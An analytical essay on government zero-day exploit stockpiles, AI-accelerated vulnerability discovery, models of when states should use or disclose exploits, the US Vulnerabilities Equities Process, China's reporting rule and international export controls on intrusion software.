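System owners, meanwhile, have become slower to patch. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives its main figures. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, which organisations should fix first. They had fully fixed only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The report, quoted by CyberScoop, says this is because organisations often have more flaws than they have time to fix.

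Verizon collected these data before the surge in AI discovery, so AI did not cause the delay, though it has since added to the number of patches waiting to be installed. It makes sense to fix the dangerous flaws first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing them by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the machine is and how much harm its failure would do, instead of by severity scores alone. Fixing the right 1.4 percent would be manageable, but an organisation has to pick them out before attackers do, and a model that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours leaves little time.

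The patch itself can also be delayed. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent had a recorded fix. The ledger may be missing some fixes, and VulnCheck's review was a critical one. Still, volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a model can write reports far faster than they can read them.

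If a state already has an exploit for one of those 4,866 flaws, it will work as well as ever until the maker, who now knows about the flaw, patches it. For now, AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than patching.

### Rediscovery since AI

These 2026 figures count flaws that people have reported, fixed or exploited. None of them measures rediscovery, because they don't show how many of those flaws a government was already holding. The 2017 rates can't be used instead, because they measure rediscovery by human searchers with older tools.

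Rediscovery has probably become more common. Ablon and Bogart observed that researchers using the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues similarly argued that attackers are more likely to use an automatic testing tool if it is widely available. Thousands of people now use the same few models to search the same popular programs for flaws, and two copies of one model are more likely to find the same flaw than two people with different training. But if flaws are as plentiful as Schneier believed, even similar models may mostly find different ones.

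Researchers could test this by repeating the 2017 count on Chrome, Android and Firefox reports from 2026. They would have to separate independent finders from people who had run the same model with the same instructions. Testing secret exploits would be harder, because a group like BUSBY would have to share its collection again so researchers could check how many of the flaws a current model can find.

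If half of a government's stockpiled exploits died each year, their average life would be about 17 months. The state that finds 20 flaws a year would hold 29 instead of 138, and would need to find 96 a year to keep 138. That would be hard for a team of human researchers, but a state with a model like Mythos may only need to pay for more computing time.

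## Use, keep or disclose: the choices a perishable exploit forces on a state

A state that holds a secret exploit can use it, save it for later, or tell the software's maker about the flaw. Using the exploit may alert the target, saving it risks losing it to a patch, and disclosing the flaw gives up the exploit for certain.

Strategists disagree about how an exploit's perishability affects a state in a crisis. Krepinevich saw a "use-it-or-lose-it dynamic", in which a state attacks early because its advantage may soon vanish. Martin Libicki had argued the opposite in *Conquest in Cyberspace* (2007), writing that a cyberweapon, like surprise, "is best saved for when it is most needed". *A matter of time* quotes both. Nuclear planners worried about the same pressure to attack early, since a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them before it comes.

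Krepinevich was thinking of an exploit that stops working while it sits unused, and Libicki of one that stops working because somebody used it. Both happen, so whether a state should use an exploit or keep it depends on which is more likely.

### The timing model

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, put both risks into one equation. They divide time into periods, say years, and ask when the owner of an exploit should use it. The equation needs four quantities:

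- Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit left unused this year will still work next year.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used this year will still work next year. It is normally lower than P.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- V is the value of holding the exploit, counting all the uses it may have in future.

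The stakes, s, are what the state would gain by using the exploit this year. They are high in a war and low in a quiet year. The state knows the current stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when the next crisis will come.

If the state uses the exploit, it gains s now and has a chance S of still holding something worth V next year. If it waits, it gains nothing now but has the better chance P. Using the exploit is the better choice when

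s + wSV > wPV, which is the same as s > w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the exploit. P − S is how much using it raises the risk of losing it, and wV is the size of that loss.

V itself depends on how patient the state is. Suppose it uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold T. Let q be the chance that they do in a given year, and G the average stakes in those years. Then

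V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

The state should pick the threshold that makes V largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by having the roll of a fair die set the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. The comparison here uses w = 0.9 and S = 0.3 for two exploits, one that keeps well (P = 0.8) and one that doesn't (P = 0.4).

| Use the exploit when stakes are at least | V if P = 0.8 | V if P = 0.4 |
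|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| 2 | 5.09 | 4.66 |
| 3 | **5.17** | 4.29 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 2.82 | 1.53 |

With P = 0.8, the best policy is to wait for stakes of 3 or more. The rule gives the same result, since 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) × 5.17 is 2.33, which is more than 2 but less than 3. With P = 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.43, which is below even the lowest stakes, so the state should use the exploit at once. Libicki is therefore right about exploits that stay usable if held but are exposed when used, and Krepinevich is right about exploits that will soon be useless anyway.

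With S fixed at 0.3, the state does better to wait than to use the exploit at once only if P is above about 0.53. At the death rate in the RAND study of zero-days, P would be about 0.87, and the state would wait for stakes of 3. If AI models came to expose half of a government's exploits each year, P would be 0.5 and the state would have no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that the growing market for zero-days would have the same general effect, because more searching lowers persistence and so leads to earlier use.

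High stealth also favours early use. When P = 0.8 and S = 0.7, using an exploit only slightly reduces its chance of remaining usable, so the best policy is to use it whatever the stakes.

In international politics a few events matter far more than the rest, which makes waiting more attractive. If the six stakes are changed to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a state with P = 0.8 and S = 0.3 should wait until the stakes are at least 16. It would then use the exploit in only one year out of three. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn that a country shouldn't judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees in quiet years.

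### What the model leaves out

The model has only one decision-maker, so it leaves out retaliation, which would make states more patient. If every use of the P = 0.8 exploit in the die example drew a response that reduced the attacker's gain by 2, the state would wait for stakes of 4 instead of 3.

The ability to replace exploits, by contrast, favours early use. The model assumes that a lost exploit is gone for good, but a state that can find or buy another loses only the price of the new one. If a replacement cost 1, the expected loss from use would fall from 2.33 to at most 0.45, and the state would no longer wait. AI models that write exploits therefore encourage early use both by shortening the life of old exploits and by making new ones cheaper. Spying will probably increase before blackouts do, because a government that discovers a spy in its network seldom retaliates as it would after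 an attack on its power grid.

The stakes in the model also jump at random, whereas in a real crisis they build gradually. Smeets suggests in *A matter of time* that an exploit is more like an American option, a contract that lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price on any day before it expires. The value of using the exploit would drift up and down, and would fall suddenly if somebody else used the same flaw.

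Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to several past decisions. In 2012, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. The attack had little stealth. Aramco noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days, and errors in the code suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the timing to the stakes, because Iran wanted to show soon after Stuxnet that it was not passive. In a case without any hacking, they find that China used its leverage too early and for too little. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, and in September 2010 it cut them off during a quarrel with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but then it and other countries invested in production elsewhere, weakening leverage that China might otherwise have kept for years.

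These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured persistence, stealth or stakes beforehand, and almost any decision looks sensible if one infers high stakes from the fact that a government acted. The estimates were also shaky. Axelrod and Iliev put persistence close to 1 for browser flaws because an earlier study had found that outsiders rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of them in three years. Herr, Schneier and Morris later found much higher rediscovery rates for the same browsers.

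A larger omission is the third choice, disclosing the flaw to the software's maker. The exploit's owner has no reason to consider it because, in the model, the flaw threatens only the target. Real governments run the same software as their rivals, so the flaw can threaten them too.

### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA) once had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It could take over a computer without the user doing anything. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. One former employee compared the results to "fishing with dynamite". Officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but continued to withhold it.

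In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

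NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't get their files back by paying. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan gives about the same figure and says NotPetya is probably still the costliest destructive cyberattack.

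*Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), an American law review article, cites both attacks as illustrations of the risk in a government's use of secret flaws. Both do illustrate it, but the NSA's share of the blame is hard to determine. Microsoft's patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did, so the victims had had some time to install it. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter patched ones, so some of the $10 billion would have been lost even without EternalBlue. But if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and most would have replaced or updated their machines by then. Outsiders can assess the harm from keeping the flaw but not the benefits, because what the agency learned in those five years is secret.

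The harm also came from a theft, whereas the usual argument about keeping flaws is about whether rivals will find them independently. A flaw that no rival would have found can still be stolen from the agency that found it.

### Who decides in the United States

The United States already had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. ("Equities" is Washington's word for agencies' interests in a decision.) The government wrote the first charter in 2010 and kept the process secret until 2014, when it had to deny a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts this history. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA had reviewed the flaws it held without involving the other agencies, although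 the charter required it to do so.

Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that the Shadow Brokers' leak brought new demands for openness, and the White House published a revised charter in November 2017. Among the participating agencies listed by The Washington Times (2017), the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department may want to use a flaw, while the Treasury and the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security worry more about American companies and infrastructure. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the NSA also runs the secretariat, so the agency with perhaps the most to lose from disclosure does the administrative work.

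An agency that finds a zero-day sends the secretariat a description of the flaw and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect them. If they can't agree, they vote. After a vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. If the vote is to keep it, the board reviews the decision a year later, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using the same flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may use the exploit.

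The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Its criteria include how severe the flaw is, how many people it exposes and how likely others are to find it. In an invented example, if an exploit brings in intelligence worth $10 million a year and a rival who found the flaw would do $100 million of damage with it, the board should keep the flaw only if the chance of a rival finding and using it within the year is below 10 percent. RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of about 6 percent would favour keeping it, and the 12.7 percent rate reported by Herr and colleagues would favour disclosure, although neither study measured discovery by hostile states.

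The damage is no easier to estimate. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that even Microsoft can't tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain a given piece of its code. She doubts that a government board can do better.

Agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under a similar understanding. They only have to report that they excluded it. American agencies now rely more on private suppliers, so this exemption may cover a growing share of the flaws they hold. A seller will want a non-disclosure agreement if it plans to sell the same flaw to others, so the exemption also covers flaws that other customers probably have, which are the ones most worth fixing.

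The public knows very little about the results. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed, without giving a number. The only published count is in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and ten had come before the board in earlier years. The number that have been patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

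If the 29 new disclosures were 90 percent of the new flaws reviewed, the board kept about three. At that rate, and with RAND's average life of 6.9 years, the reviewed stockpile would level off at around 22 flaws, and giving up ten in one year would have removed nearly half of it. That is possible, but the board may instead have kept more than 10 percent, or agencies may have been holding many flaws from earlier years, and the single page doesn't include enough information to tell which.

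The 2017 charter still appears to govern the process. Because it is a policy rather than a law, a president can change it after notifying Congress's intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has studied the process for years, told Zetter Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it. In September 2026, he and Michael Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the process. In a single Firefox update, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to The CyberWire. That is about seven times as many as the whole American government disclosed in a year. A board that allows five days for comments on each flaw could not have handled them one at a time.

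On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that operates alongside the VEP and uses AI models, including Mythos, to find and rank flaws and coordinate the fixes. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* lists the Treasury, the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, open-source developers and infrastructure operators among the participants. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much but that the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that a database of unfixed flaws from AI companies, security firms and agencies will attract hackers. The NSA's experience with EternalBlue supports the warning. Since the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, a company that reports a flaw also has reason to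 ask whether US government hackers will see it before the patch is released.

### China's reporting rule

A Chinese rule in force since September 2021 requires vendors to report flaws to the industry ministry, and these flaws also reach the Ministry of State Security. The rule also forbids people from disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

The VEP concerns flaws that the American government has found or acquired, whereas China's rule brings in the work of independent researchers.

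In an early case from November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a component of much of the world's business software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended its partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. The rules require only vendors to report within two days, and Alibaba wasn't Log4j's vendor, so the penalty showed Chinese researchers that officials expected more than the rules required.

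The timing model suggests that an intelligence service should use a flaw from such a report immediately or not at all. The maker already knows about the flaw, so a patch is probably weeks away and persistence is close to zero. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 found that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and judged that this probably reflected the first full year of the rule. The evidence is mostly the timing of the increase, and Chinese groups were getting better at finding flaws anyway. But the rule clearly creates an incentive to use reported flaws quickly, even if the ministry's officials only meant to speed up patching.

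The rule has drawbacks for China. Researchers who don't want to arm the state may stop reporting flaws or stop looking for them, and foreign companies may trust Chinese researchers less. The rule also does little for a government that wants to stockpile exploits for a war, since reported flaws rarely stay open for long in products that are regularly patched.

### Buying every flaw

In a 2014 speech at the Black Hat security conference, Dan Geer proposed that the United States offer ten times what any other buyer would pay for a flaw and publish every flaw it bought. Geer was then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that serves the CIA. Under his plan, software makers would fix the published flaws, and other governments' secret stockpiles would shrink as people sold the same flaws to Washington.

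The plan works only if flaws are few. Suppose the government buys 50 flaws a year in some product, picked at random, while a rival secretly holds 20. If the product contains 200 flaws, the government buys a quarter of them in the first year, and the rival can expect to lose five of its 20. If the product contains 20,000, the rival can expect to lose one every 20 years. In either case, new code adds new flaws. Axelrod and Iliev thought the supply of flaws was very large and constantly replenished, citing more than 800 serious problems found in Chrome in three years and more than 400 in Firefox.

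The 271 flaws in one Firefox update suggest that even a heavily searched browser had many left, but they don't prove that the supply is endless. Mozilla thought skilled people could have found all of them with enough time, so Mythos may be using up a finite supply faster. Running an equally good model on each new version would show whether it finds fewer flaws. Even if it does, a better model may find flaws that the last one missed, so whether few seem to remain depends partly on the searcher's skill.

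AI also means that Geer's plan no longer makes financial sense. An offer of ten times the market price would bring in everyone with access to a model. At only $10,000 each, the roughly 100,000 flaws published in 2026 by mid-November would have cost $1 billion, although attackers exploit very few of them. A government with its own model could find flaws for much less money and give the results away. The harder problem is that Geer assumed publication would lead to a fix. When maintainers can't keep up, publishing a flaw mainly helps attackers.

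### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a choice like a government's when it learned what its Mythos model could do. It could have sold the model to anyone, kept it to itself, or used it to get flaws fixed. Under Project Glasswing, it gave early access to about a dozen named partners, including Apple and Google, and to a few dozen other organisations. It also reports the flaws it finds to the makers of the affected software. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, calls this one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own, almost multinational equities process.

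Anthropic's disclosure rules are simpler than the government's. Sonatype, which sells software security tools, describes them in *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026). The software's maker has 90 days from Anthropic's report to fix the flaw and can get 45 more, after which Anthropic publishes it. There is no vote on disclosure, and Anthropic keeps no category of flaws for attack. Anthropic also tells the public more about fixes, through its ledger, than the intelligence agencies do.

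Sulmeyer supports the government's process but says in the interview that it is disappointing when officials disclose a flaw and the maker then delays fixing it. A deadline is meant to prevent that. He expected Anthropic's report after 90 days to be a good test of how urgently its partners acted. By November, most of the flaws in the ledger still had no recorded fix. A deadline can hurry a company with engineers to spare, but it doesn't give a volunteer maintainer more time. If Anthropic publishes on time, it may expose the volunteer's users to attack. If it waits, it keeps a growing collection of unfixed flaws that a thief would value as highly as the NSA's tools.

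Glasswing also changes which exploits governments can keep. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article, predicts that models like Mythos will find flaws that intelligence services have used for years, that the services will lose sources as makers patch those flaws, and that each will then race to build new exploits with AI. One would expect this if exploits become shorter-lived and cheap to replace. The article also asserts that some of the flaws Mythos found were old state exploits, but it gives no evidence, and a flaw in old code doesn't show that any state knew about it.

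A private company now influences how long the NSA's exploits last. Axios (2026) reported that the NSA had access to the company's model, Mythos Preview, when the defensive agency CISA did not. The NSA can use the model to protect government systems as well as to find flaws to exploit. But if the offensive side of a government is the first to get the best tool for finding flaws, it will also be the first to decide which flaws the rest of the government hears about.

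Anthropic can hold back its model, but others are catching up. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the open Chinese model Kimi K3 to find previously unknown flaws. A board in Washington that votes to keep a flaw for another year now has to consider everyone who might run such a model on the same code, and it cannot identify them from any company's customer list.

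## Export controls on exploits and hacking tools

The equities process covers only flaws that the American government holds, so it doesn't apply to a company in Milan that sells an exploit to a foreign police force, or to a researcher in Texas who sells one to a broker in Moscow. Governments try to regulate those sales through export controls, which require a seller to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. People who want governments to control exploits as weapons often mean this kind of law, and states have been trying it since 2013.

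### What it means in law to control something as a weapon

A government that controls arms exports publishes a munitions list of military goods. Anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad has to apply for a licence. Officials consider the item, the buyer and the stated use, and then refuse the licence or grant it, sometimes with conditions such as a ban on resale. Exporting a listed item without a licence is a crime.

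A separate list covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a precise machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. The rules for these items are usually lighter, and many exports to friendly countries need no individual licence. In the United States, the State Department runs the munitions list and the Commerce Department runs the dual-use list, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*.

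Many countries base their export control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement whose 42 members include the United States, Russia and India, but not China or Israel. Members change the lists by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. Each member then writes the changes into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, points out that the arrangement covers only transfers and does not restrict what members develop, keep or use. Even perfect export controls would therefore not limit states' own arsenals.

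Export law also covers knowledge. Emailing a blueprint abroad counts as an export. Under American law, so does explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office, which is called a deemed export. The Department of Justice's *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military-Related Technology to China* describes an engineer who took a work laptop containing unclassified data on a missile guidance system on a personal trip to China. He had no export licence, so carrying the data over the border was a crime whether or not anyone in China saw it.

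Control lists go out of date, so many states also have catch-all clauses, which let officials require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer or the likely use worries them. Sanctions apply to a person or company instead of a product. When the US Treasury sanctions someone, it freezes their American property and generally forbids Americans to deal with them.

Exploits can fall under either of the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. The *Munitions List* (2022) covers software specially designed or modified for "military offensive cyber operations", including programs meant to damage or disrupt equipment that is itself on the list. Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, dates this entry to December 2019, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the European Union adopted the same wording two months later.

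A program written to disable a tank's fire control would clearly qualify as a military item. An iPhone exploit would be harder to classify, because police forces, spies and soldiers can all use it, and its author may not know which will. Stuxnet would also have been difficult to classify, since it attacked ordinary industrial controllers and intelligence agencies reportedly ran the operation. Whether most of the trade in exploits is controlled therefore depends on the dual-use list.

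### The entries of 2013

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that governments had used Western surveillance products against dissidents. Korzak names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the companies involved. Human rights groups campaigned for export controls, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar members added two kinds of technology to the dual-use list. The addition of systems for monitoring whole internet networks caused little argument, but the entries on "intrusion software" were disputed for years.

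A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. Its author must have designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The phone exploit chain in the first section meets both conditions because it escapes the confinement around the picture-opening program and makes the phone run the intruder's code.

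However, intrusion software is not itself on the list. In the wording now in force, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) sets out, the entries cover:

- systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software (entry 4.A.5);
- software specially designed or modified for the same purposes (4.D.4);
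- technology, meaning technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c).

The list therefore covers the console a spyware company uses to prepare an attack, send it to a phone and control the implant, but not the implant itself. John King, a British official, explained why in a set of slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each piece of intrusion software is different, and if the list included it, anyone who took an infected computer abroad could violate export controls. A journalist who flew from Paris to New York with a hacked phone would have exported a controlled item without knowing it.

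King's slides also give examples of what needs a licence. Malware kits for police forces do, as does commercial software for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Malware samples, reports to companies that reward people for finding flaws, and open-source penetration-testing software don't. The rules exempt anything available to the public without restrictions, so an open-source program can be exempt while a commercial program that does the same job needs a licence.

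The entries do not control a finished exploit that meets the definition of intrusion software. But customers seldom buy only the exploit. The seller may also explain the flaw, describe how the code gets past each defence and help adapt it when the target's software changes. All of this appears to be technology for developing intrusion software, which one of the entries covers. A program that packages the exploit and sends it to a target falls under the other two entries.

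The fullest account of how governments interpret these rules is the *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published with funding from the British Foreign Office. Some governments have indicated that the entries cover transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that they do, unless the transfer is part of reporting a flaw to get it fixed. A company that develops exploits for governments also thought the entries covered its exports. However, the entries never mention exploits, so another country's officials could interpret them more narrowly.

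### A researcher emails a proof

Suppose a researcher in London finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan. She emails the maker a description of the flaw, an explanation of how to get past the router's defences, and a short program that demonstrates the flaw by making the router run a harmless command.

Under the 2013 text, the email is an export because it leaves Britain. The program counts as intrusion software because it defeats a defence and makes the router run outside instructions, but intrusion software isn't on the list. The explanation is more of a problem because it describes how to turn the flaw into a working exploit, and that is arguably technology for developing intrusion software. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell her to apply for a licence and wait.

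She could avoid needing a licence by posting everything on a public website, because public information is exempt. The rule would then discourage her from telling the only company able to fix the flaw, while leaving her free to publish it where any attacker could read it.

British officials read the text less strictly. King's slides from July 2017 list bug reports as uncontrolled, though the members had not yet added an exemption for them. The researcher's legal position therefore depended on how her country interpreted the text.

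### The American draft and the exemptions

The United States interpreted the controls broadly in a draft rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in May 2015. Controlled technology would have included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and officials would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities.

The bureau received nearly 300 comments, and many were hostile. Google wrote that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Its security staff came from and worked in many countries, so under the rules on deemed exports, a conversation between two colleagues about a new flaw could have required a licence. Others objected that a licence can take weeks, while an organisation under attack needs help the same day.

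Most of these were predictions, but at least one harm did occur. Japan had already put the 2013 entries into its law, and in September 2015 HP withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo. The contest paid researchers for new exploits and passed the flaws to the phones' makers. Its organiser said HP had spent more than $1 million on legal advice and concluded that the export rules made the event too risky.

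The United States dropped the draft the same year and asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text. In 2016 they narrowed the entries on systems and software. The original wording had covered products for "communication with" intrusion software, which could have included a defender's program for contacting malware to study it. The new wording refers to command and control.

In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on knowledge. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Under an accompanying note, governments may still check whether an exporter who relies on the exemptions qualifies for them.

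The London researcher can now send her email without a licence. If she sends the same material to someone else, the answer may change.

| What she sends, and to whom | 2013 text | Text since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and proof, to the router's maker | Arguably needs a licence | Exempt |
| The same, to a foreign team cleaning up an attack that used the flaw | Arguably needs a licence | Exempt |
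| The same, to a client abroad who hired her to test its network | Arguably needs a licence | Unclear |
| The same, to an exploit broker in the United Arab Emirates | Arguably needs a licence | Needs a licence, on the reading some governments have adopted |
| A private tool for building and delivering exploits, to the router's maker | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence |
| Everything, on a public website | No licence | No licence |

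The tool still needs a licence because the 2017 exemptions cover only the technology entries. The example of the foreign client comes from Bromley and Brockmann, who found that companies remain unsure about exploits written to test a customer's defences when nobody reports the flaw to the maker.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the amended controls into American law with a rule issued in October 2021, eight years after the arrangement's members agreed on the first version. Korzak argues that the dispute weakened the controls well beyond the United States, because the arrangement's largest economy was not applying them for most of that time.

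### Whether officials can tell attack from defence

The objection behind the 2015 dispute was that defenders and attackers often write the same code, a problem that no list of exemptions fully solves. Someone who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous often has to write an exploit for it, following the same steps and using the same tools as an attacker. A spy and a penetration tester could run identical copies of one program, and an official who examined it could not tell which of them was going to use it. A definition based on what the software does will therefore include defensive work unless it is so narrow that it misses much of what attackers buy.

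Dual-use law deals with this problem in other industries, such as machine tools, by looking at who is buying the product and why. The American rule of 2021 applies the same idea to hacking tools through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most exports of the listed items without an individual licence. The exception doesn't cover most sales to government buyers in countries such as China and Russia, or sales where the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product on computers without their owners' permission.

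Under the rule, whether software needs an export licence can depend on the buyer and the intended use. A company in Boston can, without applying for a licence, sell penetration-testing software to a Brazilian bank that wants to test its own network. It needs a licence to sell the same software to a police force in China, or to the Brazilian bank if the bank reveals that it plans to hack a competitor.

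This is a good answer to the claim that licensing is impossible in principle. But officials must still find out who the buyer is and how it will use the product, which is harder for exploits than for machine tools. An inspector can visit a factory and check that a machine is still there. An exploit takes seconds to copy, its user keeps it secret, and brokers may stand between the seller and the final customer. Exporting states often require an end-user certificate, in which the buyer promises not to resell or misuse the item. EU states have agreed on standard elements for certificates covering small arms, but Bromley and Brockmann found no equivalent for hacking tools.

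A legitimate buyer may also be dangerous. A police force can use the same exploit to find a kidnapper and then to read a journalist's messages. EU rules require officials to refuse an export when there is a clear risk that the item might be used for internal repression, so they can refuse without proving that a particular abuse will happen. But the test applies only to sales to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies, so a private company that breaks into phones for a government may fall outside it. In many countries, exporters can also challenge a refusal in court, as companies have done in Switzerland and Germany.

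Critics also say that exploits expire too fast for licensing to work. If an application takes 60 days and exploits last 6.9 years on average, as in the RAND collection, about 2 percent will have stopped working by the time officials decide. If the average life is six months, the figure rises to 28 percent, but most would still work. A sale lost to the delay costs the seller money but makes no one less safe. Delaying a report to the software's maker does much more harm, because every user stays exposed in the meantime. The need for speed is therefore a strong argument for the 2017 exemptions but a fairly weak one against licensing sales to governments.

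### The European regulation and the Pall Mall Process

The European Union adopted the 2013 entries quickly. Several of the companies that had supplied Arab governments were European, and the debate in Brussels was about how far, rather than whether, human rights concerns should restrict exports. A long reform produced Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state.

The main change for hacking tools in the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is a catch-all in Article 5. An unlisted product needs a licence if it was specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data or devices and may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Officials can tell an exporter that its product falls under this rule, and an exporter that becomes aware of such a use must inform them.

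Bromley and Brockmann report no known case of an official using Article 5 to demand a licence or of a company using it to notify the authorities. They suggest its narrow wording may be the reason. An exploit that only provides access to a computer might not count as a surveillance product. A company also has little incentive to report that its own customer is repressive. Halim (2026) argues in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* that weak EU controls leave the trade largely unchecked.

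Britain has made more use of its own catch-all. In 2022 it widened a clause on military buyers to include police and intelligence services in embargoed countries, and added China to the list of those countries. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government has since used the clause to control exports of several kinds of surveillance technology. British officials have to show who the buyer is, which is easier than predicting what the buyer will do with the technology.

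Current diplomacy takes place mainly in the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks led by Britain and France. In April 2025 the talks produced a voluntary code of practice for states. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed it, including the United States, Germany, Italy, Greece and Hungary, but China, Russia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates had not. Governments that endorse the code agree to consider the risk of repression when they license hacking tools, to license each export for a specific user and a lawful purpose, and to publish guidance for exporters.

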